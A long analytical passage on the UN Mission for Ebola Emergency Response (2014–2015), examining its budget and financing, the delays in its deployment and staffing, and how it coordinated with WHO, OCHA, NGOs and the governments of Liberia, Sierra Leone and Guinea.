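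The most persistent complaint was about senior posts. Ban proposed two Under-Secretaries-General, one of the UN's highest ranks, for Nabarro and the head of the mission. Three Assistant Secretaries-General, one rank lower, would run the country offices as Ebola Crisis Managers. The Advisory Committee asked why an Assistant Secretary-General could not lead the mission under Nabarro's guidance and directors run the country offices, since much of the work was logistics and support. It returned to the question in its final review of the mission, document A/71/810, the United Nations' *Ejercicio de lecciones extraídas sobre las actividades de coordinación de la Misión* (2017).

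There was a reasonable case for giving the heads of the country offices high rank, because they had to deal with presidents and ministers. Ban's lessons-learned report found them very effective as senior contacts for the governments. It is harder to see why the UN needed both Nabarro and a second Under-Secretary-General in Accra once the mission was shrinking. Developing countries pointed this out the following May.

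Delegates also disagreed about where the mission belonged in the UN's accounts. Ban had put it under humanitarian assistance, alongside OCHA, which was not responsible for the mission's mandate. The proposed budget was more than seven times OCHA's share of the regular budget, so the Advisory Committee feared that including it there would artificially inflate the UN's spending on relief. The Committee recommended a separate account. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, agreed, but it opposed another temporary spending authority and wanted the Assembly to adopt a proper budget.

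The Assembly chose the temporary authority and, on 29 December, raised the spending limit to $104,582,400 for the period up to 30 June 2015 in resolution 69/262. That sum included the first $49.9 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, Concluding Session with Approval of 19 Texts*, so the new money came to $54.6 million. The Advisory Committee had reached the figure by cutting Ban's request for those months by 10 per cent. The Assembly also regretted the top-heavy structure and encouraged Ban to move resources from headquarters to the affected areas.

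### What the mission cost

New cases had fallen sharply by the spring of 2015, and on 27 March Ban reduced his request to $88.1 million. The Assembly approved nearly all of it on 25 June in resolution 69/274 B, *Special subjects relating to the programme budget for the biennium 2014–2015* (United Nations, 2015). This was UNMEER's first full budget, and the mission closed five weeks later.

| Date | Step | Amount (US$ million) |
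|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2014 | Ban requests commitment authority to the end of 2014 | 49.9 |
| 9 October 2014 | Assembly grants it in resolution 69/3 | 49.9 |
| 17 November 2014 | Ban requests a full budget to the end of 2015 | 189.6 |
| 29 December 2014 | Assembly raises the authority to cover costs up to 30 June 2015 | 104.6 in total |
| 27 March 2015 | Ban submits a reduced request to the end of 2015 | 88.1 |
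| 25 June 2015 | Assembly approves a full budget | 87.8 |
| After closure | Final appropriation | 80.2 |
| After closure | Actual spending | 79.8 |

The last two figures come from the annex to document A/71/810. The mission itself accounted for $75.7 million of the spending, Nabarro's office for $2.3 million and support from UN headquarters for the rest.

The annex also contains a breakdown of the mission's own budget. These were the largest items:

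| Item | Requested in November 2014 (US$ million) | Spent (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| General operating expenses | 72.9 | 30.4 |
| Staff | 42.5 | 24.9 |
| Furniture and equipment | 31.4 | 8.0 |
| Supplies and materials | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| Contractual services | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Staff travel | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Work on premises | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Spending on staff and travel held up much better than spending on equipment and supplies. Delegates who had warned about overheads could cite these figures. But the figures do not prove waste, because a mission that coordinates others consists largely of people who travel and hold meetings.

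The Advisory Committee blamed the overestimate on poor planning and budgeting, but accepted that nobody had known how large the crisis would become. Early closure explains only part of the gap. At an even monthly rate, the November budget would have reached about $128 million by 31 July 2015, $48 million more than the UN spent. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 40th meeting* (2015), Dosseh told the Fifth Committee in May that approving the November request would have overcharged member states by more than $100 million.

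Some purchases also looked careless. The mission acquired 604 computers and printers, including almost 540 personal computers, far more than the number of staff it deployed. It took eight armoured vehicles and two ambulances, which would cost about $1.75 million to replace, from a UN reserve in Italy, even though the latest security assessment no longer required armoured vehicles in Ghana or Guinea. The Advisory Committee repeatedly asked for a full account of the spending. It received the table of final figures on 10 February 2017, more than 18 months after the mission closed, and still considered the information incomplete.

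### The trust fund

Voluntary contributions went into a separate account, the Ebola Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund, which the UN set up in September 2014 to take money from governments, companies and others. Nabarro managed it. Anthony Banbury, whom Ban had appointed Special Representative and head of the mission, led the operation on the ground but did not control the fund that paid for programmes there.

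Ban's lessons-learned report credited the fund with quickly supplying programme money to fill critical gaps in the response. Each Ebola Crisis Manager reportedly also had $1 million for quick projects. This was small compared with the cost of the epidemic, but it would have let a country office deal with a local problem without first asking for a grant.

Delegates were unsure how the trust fund related to the mission's budget, and the Group of 77 asked for an explanation at the first meeting in October. The Advisory Committee expected donations to affect how many gaps the UN would have to fill with assessed money, so it asked Ban to report all expected resources by source. But the committee's final table covers only assessed money and gives no total for the trust fund.

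Donors did not have to use the fund. Governments could choose what to give and who would handle it, which they could not do with their assessed contributions. By December, Japan had allocated $55 million to the Ebola response and pledged up to $100 million more. It had also sent 11 medical experts through WHO and donated more than 700,000 sets of protective equipment.

### Spending before planning

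Assessed funding allowed UNMEER to start work before donors paid. Voluntary contributions to the Ebola response had been slow to arrive, but once the General Assembly adopted resolution 69/3, Ban could sign contracts knowing that all member states were obliged to cover the cost. His lessons-learned report found that this helped the mission provide equipment and transport quickly.

Air transport is the clearest example. The UN Humanitarian Air Service, which the World Food Programme runs for relief workers, would have needed extra voluntary money to add flights. UNMEER could activate contracts the Secretariat already held and borrow aircraft from nearby peacekeeping missions. The Advisory Committee was not persuaded that the mission needed its own air operation, and argued that the UN should have looked harder at strengthening the existing service. That might have avoided some duplication,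 but the extra flights would still have needed funding.

The Assembly lost much of its influence over the mission's design by approving it quickly. It approved a concept in September and the first money in October, both before it saw a detailed plan. By 31 March 2015 the mission and Nabarro's office had spent $63.3 million, almost three months before the Assembly adopted a full budget. In May the Group of 77 complained that Ban was still proposing much the same senior posts that the Assembly had criticised in December. The Assembly recorded its "strong views" on the subject in June, but by then the mission was closing and there was little money left to withhold.

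The General Assembly kept control of the total by releasing the money in stages. It never authorised the full $189.6 million that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had estimated, so member states avoided most of the cost of his overestimate.

Waiting for Ban's detailed budget would have been much worse. It was not ready until 59 days after the Assembly endorsed the mission, and at September's growth rate, cases would have increased about sevenfold in that time. Delegates could not have known that the growth would slow. However, they could have made the first $49.9 million conditional on a limit on senior posts or on the share of staff in Accra. These conditions would have required no detailed budget and given the Assembly a say in the mission's structure while Ban was still recruiting.

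## How long the mission took to deploy, and why

On 7 October 2014, when the General Assembly's budget committee approved the first money for UNMEER, the mission had more than 50 staff in West Africa. Guinea had confirmed Ebola more than six months earlier. The criticism that the UN responded too late covers three delays: WHO was slow to raise the alarm, the UN was slow to set up a mission, and the mission was slow to reach full strength. UNMEER could have shortened only the third, because it did not exist during the first two.

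### The three delays

| Delay | Dates in 2014 | Length | Reported cases by the end | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the outbreak to WHO's alert | 22 March to 8 August | 139 days | More than 1,600 | WHO and the affected governments |
| Alert to mission | 8 August to 19 September | 42 days | 5,335 (on 14 September) | Ban, the heads of UN organisations and member states |
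| Mission to full strength | 19 September to between the end of October and the end of December | 6 to 15 weeks | Up to 20,206 (on 31 December) | UNMEER, the Secretariat and member states |

The first delay took up more than three-quarters of the six months before UNMEER existed. Poor data, a shortage of emergency staff and political caution all contributed. But according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015), the experts who reviewed WHO's conduct said in May 2015 that they still did not know why warnings between May and July 2014 had not produced an adequate response.

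Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had more control over the second delay. Seventeen days passed between Nabarro's appointment and the three presidents' appeal, and another 19 before Ban sent his letters. He could probably have saved a week or two by planning a mission in August, while Nabarro was still assessing the situation in the region. But the planners would have known even less about local needs. The United Nations lessons-learned report describes a tension between the urgency of the crisis and the time needed to consult people in the region.

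### From 50 staff to 211

UNMEER deployed to the region ten days after Ban's letters, according to a United Nations account, so its first staff arrived around 27 September. The four staff counts in the table come from a United Nations press release, Security Council Report's *Briefing and Consultations on Ebola* (2014), the meeting record in the UN Security Council's *Peace and security in Africa* (2014), and Lupel and Snyder, who describe the last figure as the approximate peak.

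| Date in 2014 | Staff deployed |
|---|---|
| 7 October | More than 50 |
| 10 October | About 80 |
| 14 October | 84 international staff |
| 31 December | 211 international staff and other personnel |

These sources do not all count exactly the same people, but recruitment clearly slowed. UNMEER gained about 24 people a week up to 14 October and about 11 a week from then until the end of the year. Anthony Banbury, the head of the mission, told the Council on 14 October that his 84 staff included people from WHO, UNICEF, the World Food Programme, eight UN field missions and the US Centers for Disease Control. Most of them already worked for the UN and could leave their jobs at short notice, but the mission took much longer to find the rest of its staff.

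By 31 December the mission had filled about three-quarters of its 283 planned positions, although the comparison is rough because the plan also covered Nabarro's office.

Estimates of how long UNMEER took to reach full strength vary. Lupel and Snyder write that it took about six to eight weeks, which they consider fast by UN standards but not ideal in the circumstances. They took the figure from *Saving Lives* (Kamradt-Scott, Harman, Wenham and colleagues, 2015), a University of Sydney study of the civil and military response in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The study relied on interviews, so the estimate probably reflects the judgement of people who saw the mission arrive rather than a calculation from personnel records.

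Lupel and Snyder do not define full capacity or say when the six to eight weeks began. The period ended between 31 October and 14 November if counted from the Assembly's vote, or between 12 and 26 November if counted from 1 October, the date from which Banbury measured the mission's targets. They also write that the mission's second stage began in January 2015, after the mission had reached full operating capacity, which suggests a later date. If full capacity means peak staffing, the mission took almost 15 weeks to reach it. Offices, aircraft and vehicles were working well before then, so six to eight weeks is a fair estimate for logistics but too short for staffing.

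The mission also spent part of its first month working out its role. Shortly before Banbury's briefing, Security Council Report noted that the mission's role and mandate were "still not very clear". UN organisations did not agree on who would lead each part of the response until a planning conference in Accra from 15 to 18 October, four weeks after the Assembly's vote.

### What eight weeks meant in a growing epidemic

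A delay of six or eight weeks is much more serious when cases are growing exponentially. If the number of cases doubles every *T* weeks, then after *t* weeks it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T*)

In his letters of 17 September, published by the United Nations, Ban assumed that cases would double about every three weeks. At that rate, the total would rise from the 5,335 cases reported by 14 September to about 21,300 after six weeks and 33,900 after eight.

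The assumption was somewhat pessimistic. Total reported cases had risen from 528 on 18 June to 5,335 on 14 September, a tenfold increase in 88 days, or a doubling about every 26 days. At that rate, cases would triple in six weeks and grow by a factor of about 4.4 in eight.

Ban had reasons for using a doubling time of three weeks. Half of the cases WHO had counted were no more than three weeks old, and nobody could tell whether the epidemic was speeding up. Other UN documents were more cautious. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (2014), a UN overview of needs published that September, said only that the virus "could be doubling approximately every three weeks". In a letter the following January, the United Nations (2015) wrote that new cases had been doubling every three to four weeks in September.

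Case growth then slowed to below both rates. UNMEER's *External Situation Report* (2014) of 16 October gave a total of 8,997 cases. Doubling every three weeks would have produced about 15,300 by then, and doubling every 26 days more than 12,000, although late reporting may explain part of the difference. By 31 December the reported total was 20,206. It had almost quadrupled in about 15 weeks, doubling about every 56 days on average.

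An epidemic grows exponentially only while each patient infects, on average, more than one other person. Faster isolation, safe burials and more cautious families all reduce that number, and all three changes were under way in the autumn. According to the United Nations, Nabarro told the Security Council on 21 November that the response capacities available to national and local authorities had "expanded substantially". UNMEER was still recruiting at the time, but many governments, charities and communities were already at work, so its delay did not leave the epidemic to grow unchecked.

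Officials had to plan without knowing that growth would slow. The US Centers for Disease Control had projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by mid-January, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. On 14 October Banbury passed on a WHO colleague's forecast of about 10,000 new cases a week by 1 December. The UN aimed to have 70 per cent of patients in care by that date, which would have required 7,000 beds. Existing plans would provide about 4,300, many without staff. Banbury also wanted to increase the number of burial teams from about 50 to about 500, with some 1,000 vehicles.

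If cases doubled every three weeks, as assumed, arriving three weeks later would have raised the number of beds needed from 7,000 to 14,000. Banbury told the Council that the UN had no other plan if the epidemic outgrew the existing one. In fact, total reported cases rose by an average of only about 1,000 a week between mid-October and the end of December. The forecast was far too high, but it was a good reason to send people and equipment before the mission was fully organised.

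### What the mission could borrow

UNMEER deployed fastest where it could use existing UN resources. By 14 October it had deployed a plane, five helicopters and 69 vehicles, and 140 more vehicles were on the way. The UN Mission in Liberia, a peacekeeping mission that had been in the country for 11 years, provided much of UNMEER's early support, lending staff, equipment and transport. It already had engineers, trucks and a base in one of the worst-affected countries, and its budget for the year to June 2015 was $427.3 million, more than five times UNMEER's final cost.

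Other parts of the UN did work that a new mission would normally organise for itself. Sinha (2015), UNMEER's former director of mission support, described these arrangements at a conference. A UN service centre in Entebbe, Uganda, processed financial and personnel transactions. The peacekeeping mission in Côte d'Ivoire helped with purchasing, and a UN logistics centre in Brindisi, Italy, provided support. The missions in Liberia and Mali and the UN Office for West Africa helped with air transport.

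The UN lent these assets before it had fully settled who would pay for them. The United Nations' *Budget Committee Approves Text on Staff Pension Fund* records that in December the Advisory Committee accepted that UNMEER's sudden deployment had required quick support. But the committee wanted UNMEER to bear the cost of borrowed resources from the day of transfer, so that member states would not pay for them twice. The African states asked for a formal agreement between UNMEER and the Liberian mission. Settling the accounts afterwards was untidy, but UNMEER would have lost some of its most valuable weeks if an agreement had to be negotiated first.

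UNMEER eventually ran three planes and five helicopters, obtained through the Secretariat's standby contracts and loans from other missions. They flew on a joint schedule with the UN Humanitarian Air Service's four planes, and by February 2015 the two services had carried 10,346 passengers on 2,078 flights. The flights were open to all emergency responders, but staff from WHO, which had the medical experts, could not use the shared booking system directly, making it harder for them to book seats.

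The World Food Programme's depot in Accra gave UNMEER a ready-made supply hub when commercial airlines had cut flights to the affected countries. Regular flights from Ghana carried people and goods to their three capitals. Many responders later objected that the mission's headquarters was so far from the patients, but even critics accepted that Accra had been a practical transit point in the early weeks.

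Ban's letters had also promised that UNMEER would buy and distribute supplies centrally. The mission soon gave up most of this role, because other UN organisations already had suppliers for protective suits and other essentials. A second purchasing system would have taken time to build and added little. Sinha reports that the World Food Programme took over the supply chain in all the affected countries, with UNMEER supplementing its work.

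This kind of speed depended on the resources the UN already had nearby. Liberia had a large peacekeeping mission and Sierra Leone had strong British support, but Guinea had no large UN operation or comparable foreign partner. Lupel and Snyder report that, by some accounts, this slowed the response there.

### Ten special administrative measures

UN rules on hiring and purchasing protect against favouritism and waste, but they are too slow for a mission that must start within days. UNMEER obtained ten special measures that relaxed these rules. Banbury told the Council that the measures let him hire staff quickly, transfer assets and buy materials. A special delegation also let the mission's own managers approve transfers of equipment to its partners, which normally needed approval from higher up.

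The United Nations lessons-learned report calls the measures vital to rapid deployment and says they let UNMEER recruit a significant number of staff. It also found that the mission could not make full use of the measures because it had no staffing strategy setting out which posts to fill first.

Sinha describes a similar problem in purchasing, where UNMEER did not fully use its emergency powers because the underlying procedures were still the ordinary ones. It also had too few staff to run the usual checks, such as having one official order goods and another approve the payment, or to convene the committees that review large purchases. This shortage undermined the emergency measures, which were meant to help a small team work quickly. Payments were also slow because the UN organisations involved used different accounting software and West African banks were inefficient at quick transfers.

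Working at this speed weakened the mission's records. The lessons-learned report acknowledges that UNMEER did not correctly apply some property rules at the start and deployed too few specialists to manage its equipment. In August 2015, after the mission had closed, officials approved the transfer of 297 assets and 21,991 expendable items that it had already given away.

The UN's internal auditor, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), rated the overall results "partially satisfactory" in its *Audit of the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response* (audit 2015/119, 14 October 2015). It made two important recommendations and no critical ones, and managers implemented both. Ban's report also cites the audit's finding that UNMEER had taken on tasks, such as information management, that other UN organisations were better placed to do. The verdict was fairly mild for a mission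 that had started in such a hurry, but it concerned how managers ran the mission and did not settle whether it had arrived soon enough.

UNMEER had to request its ten measures individually, much as earlier emergency operations had. Ban later began setting up standing measures that would take effect once the UN certified a crisis. These should reduce the negotiation needed for the next mission, but Ban warned in his report that they are "not a panacea" and will be limited in scope. A new mission will still need agreements with other organisations and lists of people it can call on.

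### The specialists the UN could not find

The Secretariat knew from staffing peacekeeping missions where to find logisticians, administrators and communications engineers. It keeps rosters of candidates it has already assessed so that managers can recruit quickly, but it had no suitable rosters of epidemiologists, anthropologists or people who could manage the care of Ebola patients. Its hiring rules also did not allow it to take on such experts temporarily at short notice.

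Some critical posts stayed empty for the mission's entire existence. Sinha lists those for community engagement, case finding, case management and safe burials as examples. Banbury had told the Council that the response had to do these four things, and would fail completely if it failed at any one of them. Other organisations did much of this work, but the vacancies left UNMEER with fewer people who understood the work it was coordinating.

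UNMEER eventually borrowed specialists from WHO, UNICEF and other UN organisations. But these organisations' staff rules did not always match the Secretariat's, and some had no existing agreement for lending people to it. Officials had to work out who would pay each person and what benefits they would receive. According to Sinha, the mission employed people on temporary assignments, temporary contracts and two kinds of loan, each with its own complications over pay and benefits.

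Even inside the Secretariat, managers were reluctant to give up their staff. Other missions did not always release people for UNMEER or keep their old jobs open for them. The mission's short duration also deterred applicants, who had to weigh a few months of dangerous work against a secure post. Those who came often left soon afterwards, and UNMEER had to start recruiting again.

UNMEER could have dealt with part of this problem in its first week by ranking its vacancies and asking each UN organisation for named specialists, instead of first looking for candidates the Secretariat did not have. A week was too short to create rosters or negotiate general loan agreements. The UN needed these in place before the epidemic, so much of the third delay was already unavoidable when the Assembly voted.

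### No agreed way to evacuate the sick

People were also reluctant to join the response because they did not know what would happen to them if they caught Ebola. Local hospitals were overwhelmed, and an infected foreign worker might need a specially equipped aircraft and a hospital abroad willing to accept an Ebola patient. Lupel and Snyder call the lack of guaranteed medical evacuation a "key disincentive". This lack made recruitment harder for UNMEER and for the aid groups whose work the mission was supposed to coordinate.

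On the day Banbury briefed the Council, a UN volunteer from the Liberian mission died of Ebola in Germany, where he had been evacuated for treatment. He was the second UN staff member to die of the disease. His case showed that evacuation was possible, but responders needed to know before they left home that a hospital would take them if they fell ill.

In an interview published by the United Nations, the chief medical officer of the mission in Liberia said that some medical staff already there wanted to resign. The officer had to search for reinforcements, which was a "very slow process", but morale improved once eight more doctors and eight nurses arrived.

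Ban, Chan, Nabarro and other senior UN officials all pressed governments to accept infected UN staff. Governments agreed only case by case, and no standing agreement covered UN personnel. The UN eventually arranged treatment for its staff within the affected countries, which gave them some reassurance without requiring a long flight. UNMEER could arrange aircraft but could not make foreign hospitals admit patients. In his report, Ban therefore urged member states to set up standby agreements to prepare for future health crises.

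## How the mission worked with WHO, other UN agencies and governments

Most of the people fighting Ebola in West Africa worked for governments, WHO, other UN organisations, charities or foreign armies, and did not have to take orders from UNMEER. UNMEER therefore had to persuade them to follow a common plan. It was much better at persuading ministers and the heads of UN organisations than at persuading the people running the response in the districts. Reviewers broadly agreed on this, but they disagreed about whether the UN should ever set up another such mission.

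### The chain of command

On paper, authority ran from Ban's office in New York to Accra, and from there to the affected capitals and the districts.

| Place | Who was in charge | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Secretary-General and his Executive Office | Oversee the mission and keep it in step with other UN organisations |
| Accra | Special Representative | Direct UN operations across the region |
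| Each affected country | Ebola Crisis Manager | Deal with the government and bring UN organisations together |
| Districts | Field crisis managers | Coordinate responders on the spot |

From October 2014 until the mission closed, the Executive Office, Ban's immediate staff, convened the heads of the main UN organisations and departments to oversee the response. Anthony Banbury, the first Special Representative, could take a problem straight to the Office, which could then raise it with the head of the organisation involved.

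Banbury needed this route because he could direct WHO and the other specialised agencies only as far as their chiefs agreed. His formal powers were weaker than the UN had suggested in *Global Response to Ebola Crisis* (2014), a fact sheet issued the day before the Assembly's vote, which placed other UN agencies under "the overall leadership and direction of a single Head of Mission".

David Nabarro, whose title Ban changed to Special Envoy on Ebola on 23 September, worked outside this chain. He dealt with donors, governments worldwide and the UN's public messages, while Banbury ran operations in the region. Nabarro also had a direct line to Banbury and to Margaret Chan, the head of WHO. Governments that helped in the response told the United Nations lessons-learned team that his Global Ebola Response Coalition, a forum for those involved, was crucial for passing information between headquarters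 and the field.

The division of work between the two men went well on the whole, but it left some UN organisations unsure whether UNMEER would carry out all of Nabarro's strategy. The strategy covered the entire UN system and included keeping essential services running and the countries stable. UNMEER had neither the money nor the expertise to do all of this.

The Ebola Crisis Managers were the most successful part of the structure. They gave each government one senior person to talk to instead of a dozen heads of agencies. Participants at a review meeting in Dakar compared them to humanitarian coordinators, who lead relief work in a country during a disaster, but thought the crisis managers had better access to governments and more power to call people together. When the UN planned the mission's closure, the heads of all its organisations wanted to keep these posts, even though some of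 those organisations had complained about much else in the mission.

### Dividing the work in Accra

At the October planning conference in Accra, UNMEER and the organisations it was leading finally agreed how to divide the work. They unanimously adopted a framework with four lines of action:

- finding patients and tracing their contacts
- treating patients, which responders called case management
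- burying the dead safely and with dignity
- engaging communities and persuading people to change risky behaviour

Each line of action and each area of supporting work had a lead organisation. WHO led on finding and treating patients, laboratories, and training health workers. UNICEF led on community engagement. The World Food Programme provided most of the logistics, and the UN Development Programme organised payments to response workers, connecting nearly 38,000 health workers to cash or electronic payment schemes. UNMEER was to look for gaps and find someone to fill them.

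The framework was much narrower than the twelve critical actions in Ban's September plan. The conference made clear that other UN organisations were responsible, under their existing mandates, for longer-term work such as keeping essential services running.

Critics thought the four lines left out too much. Lupel and Snyder report that the urgency of treating Ebola patients drew attention away from food, livelihoods and the protection of vulnerable people, while patients with other diseases went untreated. The Boston Consulting Group, which had advised WHO on the response targets, later concluded that the effort had been too "virus centric". Lupel and Snyder reply that UNMEER's particular job was to expand the response quickly enough to stop the outbreak.

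The mission never had many more than 200 people in the region, so narrowing its job was sensible. But nobody else coordinated the wider relief effort with the same authority.

### Who led on health

Under the September plan, WHO led on health and UNMEER led on operations. These roles are hard to separate in an epidemic, because deciding where to send ambulances or build a treatment centre is both a medical and a logistical decision.

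Ban's planners intended WHO to nominate a senior health official as Banbury's deputy, so that medical and operational leaders would work in the same office. The UN organisations dropped this arrangement at the Accra conference, arguing that the outbreak was changing quickly and that WHO's most senior expert had to keep adjusting the strategy to local conditions. Chan's own special representative for Ebola travelled around the region instead.

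This was a fair reason to have a travelling expert, but it did not justify leaving Accra without a medical deputy. The United Nations team concluded that UNMEER had needed both. A resident deputy could have helped it find epidemiologists sooner and keep its health team fully staffed. WHO provided a director to oversee that team, but at a lower rank. Without a deputy in place, Nabarro often supplied the medical strategy when he was in the region, although his job was global. WHO later kept a senior official in the region more consistently, and responders found that person highly effective.

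Duplication was clearer in information work, where it was part of the UN's plan. Ban gave the mission this job in his September letters, published by the United Nations, although WHO already collected the case figures. The Accra framework then confirmed WHO's lead on technical information. OCHA had also been sending information specialists to the affected countries since March. UN organisations later agreed with the auditors that UNMEER should have left this work to others.

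UNMEER brought in outside statisticians and anthropologists who improved responders' understanding of where the outbreak was heading and how communities might react. But it could have done this without setting up a separate information operation.

WHO's Ebola field coordinators had a clearly defined role in the districts, but UNMEER's field crisis managers did not always have one. UNMEER also struggled to find qualified people willing to go, and some of those it sent were too junior to coordinate doctors, charities and local officials. The United Nations team called UNMEER "markedly less effective" in the districts.

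The field crisis managers probably damaged the mission's reputation most, because they were the only part of it that many responders ever met. A second coordinator is useful only if people know which decisions that coordinator makes. Otherwise, a charity opening a treatment centre must inform two people and has no clear way to settle a disagreement between them.

### The tools OCHA already had

OCHA had standard ways of doing much of what UNMEER was trying to organise. The table compares OCHA's main tools with what happened during the Ebola response.

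| OCHA tool | Purpose | What happened in the Ebola response |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Bring UN bodies and charities together by type of need | Activated in Liberia; UNMEER built its own structure around the four lines of action |
| Humanitarian country team | Lets the main relief organisations in a country plan together | UNMEER set up a similar body for UN organisations, called the Ebola response team |
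| Rosters of field coordinators | Send experienced people to districts at short notice | UNMEER recruited its own field crisis managers |
| Financial tracking | Shows what donors have given and what is still missing | Nabarro's office tracked funds with OCHA, but governments wanted faster figures in each country |

OCHA sent a disaster assessment team to Liberia in September, and after UNMEER's creation more than 140 OCHA staff supported the response through the mission, WHO and the UN's permanent representatives in the three countries. But OCHA never deployed as many people or as wide a range of specialists as it would have sent to a level-three emergency.

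Critics mainly argued that UNMEER lost time by replacing familiar procedures with new ones. Relief workers had to learn new names, meetings and reporting lines during the epidemic. People in the affected countries told the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel that UNMEER took "two critical months" to establish itself, even though parts of the cluster system were available. Lupel and Snyder are more sympathetic to the mission but agree that developing new coordination procedures took time and caused a good deal of friction.

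Nobody measured how much of the two months was spent on procedures. The two months match the six to eight weeks that UNMEER took to get its logistics working. Much of the delay would therefore have occurred under any procedures, because the mission would still have needed staff, vehicles and offices.

A panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine also criticized the creation of UNMEER, arguing in *Will Ebola Change the Game?* (*The Lancet*, 2015) that it bypassed OCHA and further blurred responsibility for international coordination. Lupel and Snyder quote this passage.

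Defenders of UNMEER repeated the objection that clusters could not provide command. Some officials also feared that activating them would bring in every lead agency and make the response unwieldy. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel answered that the UN could have activated only the clusters it needed.

UNMEER could have combined a special mission with OCHA's tools, although both sides tended to treat them as alternatives. Its head could have held the authority while OCHA's coordinators worked under him in the districts. The UN moved towards this after UNMEER closed, when OCHA took over field coordination in a WHO-led arrangement. UNMEER had also combined the two during the mission, when Ebola reached Mali and it moved equipment there from Liberia with the Logistics Cluster's help.

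UNMEER also displaced a newer body, the subregional Ebola operations coordination centre, which closed after about two months when the UN set up the mission. Eleven countries had asked for such a hub, and it cost less than UNMEER because participating organisations lent it staff. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel thought the centre could have coordinated the regional response and might serve as a future model. It had governments' support and drew in some donors, but two months is too short to show that it could have handled the epidemic at its peak.

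### Whom the mission coordinated

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) ran many of the treatment centres but did not know whether UNMEER was supposed to coordinate them, as OCHA would have done in a normal disaster. Ban's letters suggested that it was. He promised that UNMEER would give strategic direction to the UN system and "other implementing partners on the ground", and in November he wrote that it would "scale up and lead" the efforts of international and local NGOs, among others.

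In practice UNMEER concentrated on coordinating the UN. Lupel and Snyder found that international NGOs, local civil society groups and affected communities were missing from its early consultations. Confusion about its role with NGOs lasted for months. *The Ebola response in West Africa* (DuBois, Wake and colleagues, 2015), a study for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, reports that the president of MSF still believed in March 2015 that UNMEER was supposed to coordinate NGOs in the field. By then UNMEER had been operating for almost six months, and MSF was one of the most important organisations in the response.

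The UN could defend limiting UNMEER to coordinating UN organisations, since the mission was struggling to do even that and had no authority over NGOs. But the UN should then have told NGOs who would coordinate them. Leaving them out also had medical consequences, because local people already knew their community workers and volunteers, who could have helped to win families' cooperation.

### The argument over Accra

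Ban put the mission's headquarters in Accra rather than in one of the three worst-affected countries because officials worried about staff safety and whether staff could get in and out. Accra had a ready supply depot, an air link and a willing host government.

Relief workers objected to UNMEER's headquarters being outside the affected countries because they normally try to work as close to an emergency as possible. Peacekeepers also usually place their headquarters in the country where they operate, yet many of UNMEER's designers came from the UN's peacekeeping departments. Lupel and Snyder report that the distance reinforced an impression of UNMEER as a remote organisation that gave orders from above. Some front-line responders said they had only peripheral contact with its staff.

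Officials from the affected countries and several partner organisations later suggested that basing the headquarters in one of those countries would have allowed quicker decisions. The headquarters would have been closer to one national response, but staff would still have had to fly to the other two countries. Recruitment, already difficult, would also have been harder.

The size of the Accra headquarters was much harder to defend than its location. Participants in all three round tables in the United Nations review agreed that the headquarters should have had far fewer staff relative to the country offices. Many thought the mission should have moved people towards the outbreak much earlier. Accra could have remained a small transport and supply base, with most managers in the affected capitals.

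UNMEER eventually moved in this direction. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the programme budget for the biennium 2014-2015* (2015), a May report by the General Assembly's budget advisers, has an annex on moving resources from Accra and Liberia to Sierra Leone and Guinea. By the end of that month, the Accra headquarters had closed except as a transit hub, and new cases had been falling for months.

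### Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea

UNMEER had identical staffing plans for its offices in three countries, though their national responses were very different. Its usefulness in each country depended on who was already there and how well it fitted in with them.

The mission had its easiest start in Liberia because government leadership was strong and peacekeepers were already there. The Ebola Crisis Manager joined both the UN country team and the peacekeeping mission's senior management team, so he could work through existing meetings. The United Nations team found that UNMEER fitted in better with existing structures in Liberia than elsewhere. This fit makes UNMEER's contribution there harder to identify, because much of the UN's response would have continued without it.

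In Sierra Leone, responders most often praised UNMEER for its part in the Western Area Surge, an intensive campaign around Freetown in late 2014. The mission sent a team that included senior WHO experts, brought in ambulances and flew in a European Union laboratory from Liberia. It also checked that enough beds, laboratories and community workers were in place. The campaign helped responders rely less on large, fixed treatment centres as the virus shifted from place to place.

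The surge suited UNMEER because it needed several organisations to act together for a short time in a defined area. It also needed aircraft and the ability to move equipment from one country to another, which a purely national body would have found difficult.

Guinea, which lacked such outside support, most needed coordination but had fewer people and resources for UNMEER to coordinate. The mission filled a gap by setting up a group through which donors could work together. Distrust was harder to deal with. After a long period of civil upheaval, many Guineans had little faith in the authorities. When members of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel visited in 2015, patients who had not been on any list of known contacts were still turning up, and some were reluctant to say whom they had met.

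A better plan would have given Guinea more staff and Liberia fewer from the outset. Defenders of the original design replied that the situation was changing too fast for detailed consultation, and that the regional structure let UNMEER move people and equipment later. That is a reasonable defence of the first few weeks, although Nabarro had already visited the region and the UN knew where it had peacekeepers.

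UNMEER also helped governments run their own responses. Officials credited it with getting national Ebola operations centres working properly and introducing daily meetings where responders shared information and made decisions. In Sierra Leone it helped find office space where organisations could work side by side. These contributions were modest, but they strengthened the governments' leadership in a way that a bigger UN office in Accra could not.

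### From command to coordination

UNMEER was centralised at first. Its leaders in Accra made most of the important decisions, with advice from senior WHO officials but little information from the field. Banbury had managed support for UN field missions, and his experience was useful when the most urgent job was to bring in vehicles, aircraft and supplies. Lupel and Snyder think central control may have helped UNMEER expand the response quickly but reduced consultation with the people who would carry it out.

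Resentment grew, and UN organisations already working in the field pressed for change through the Executive Office. In December 2014 the mission began to shift from issuing directions to coordinating the work of others. The General Assembly's budget resolution that month added to the pressure for this change.

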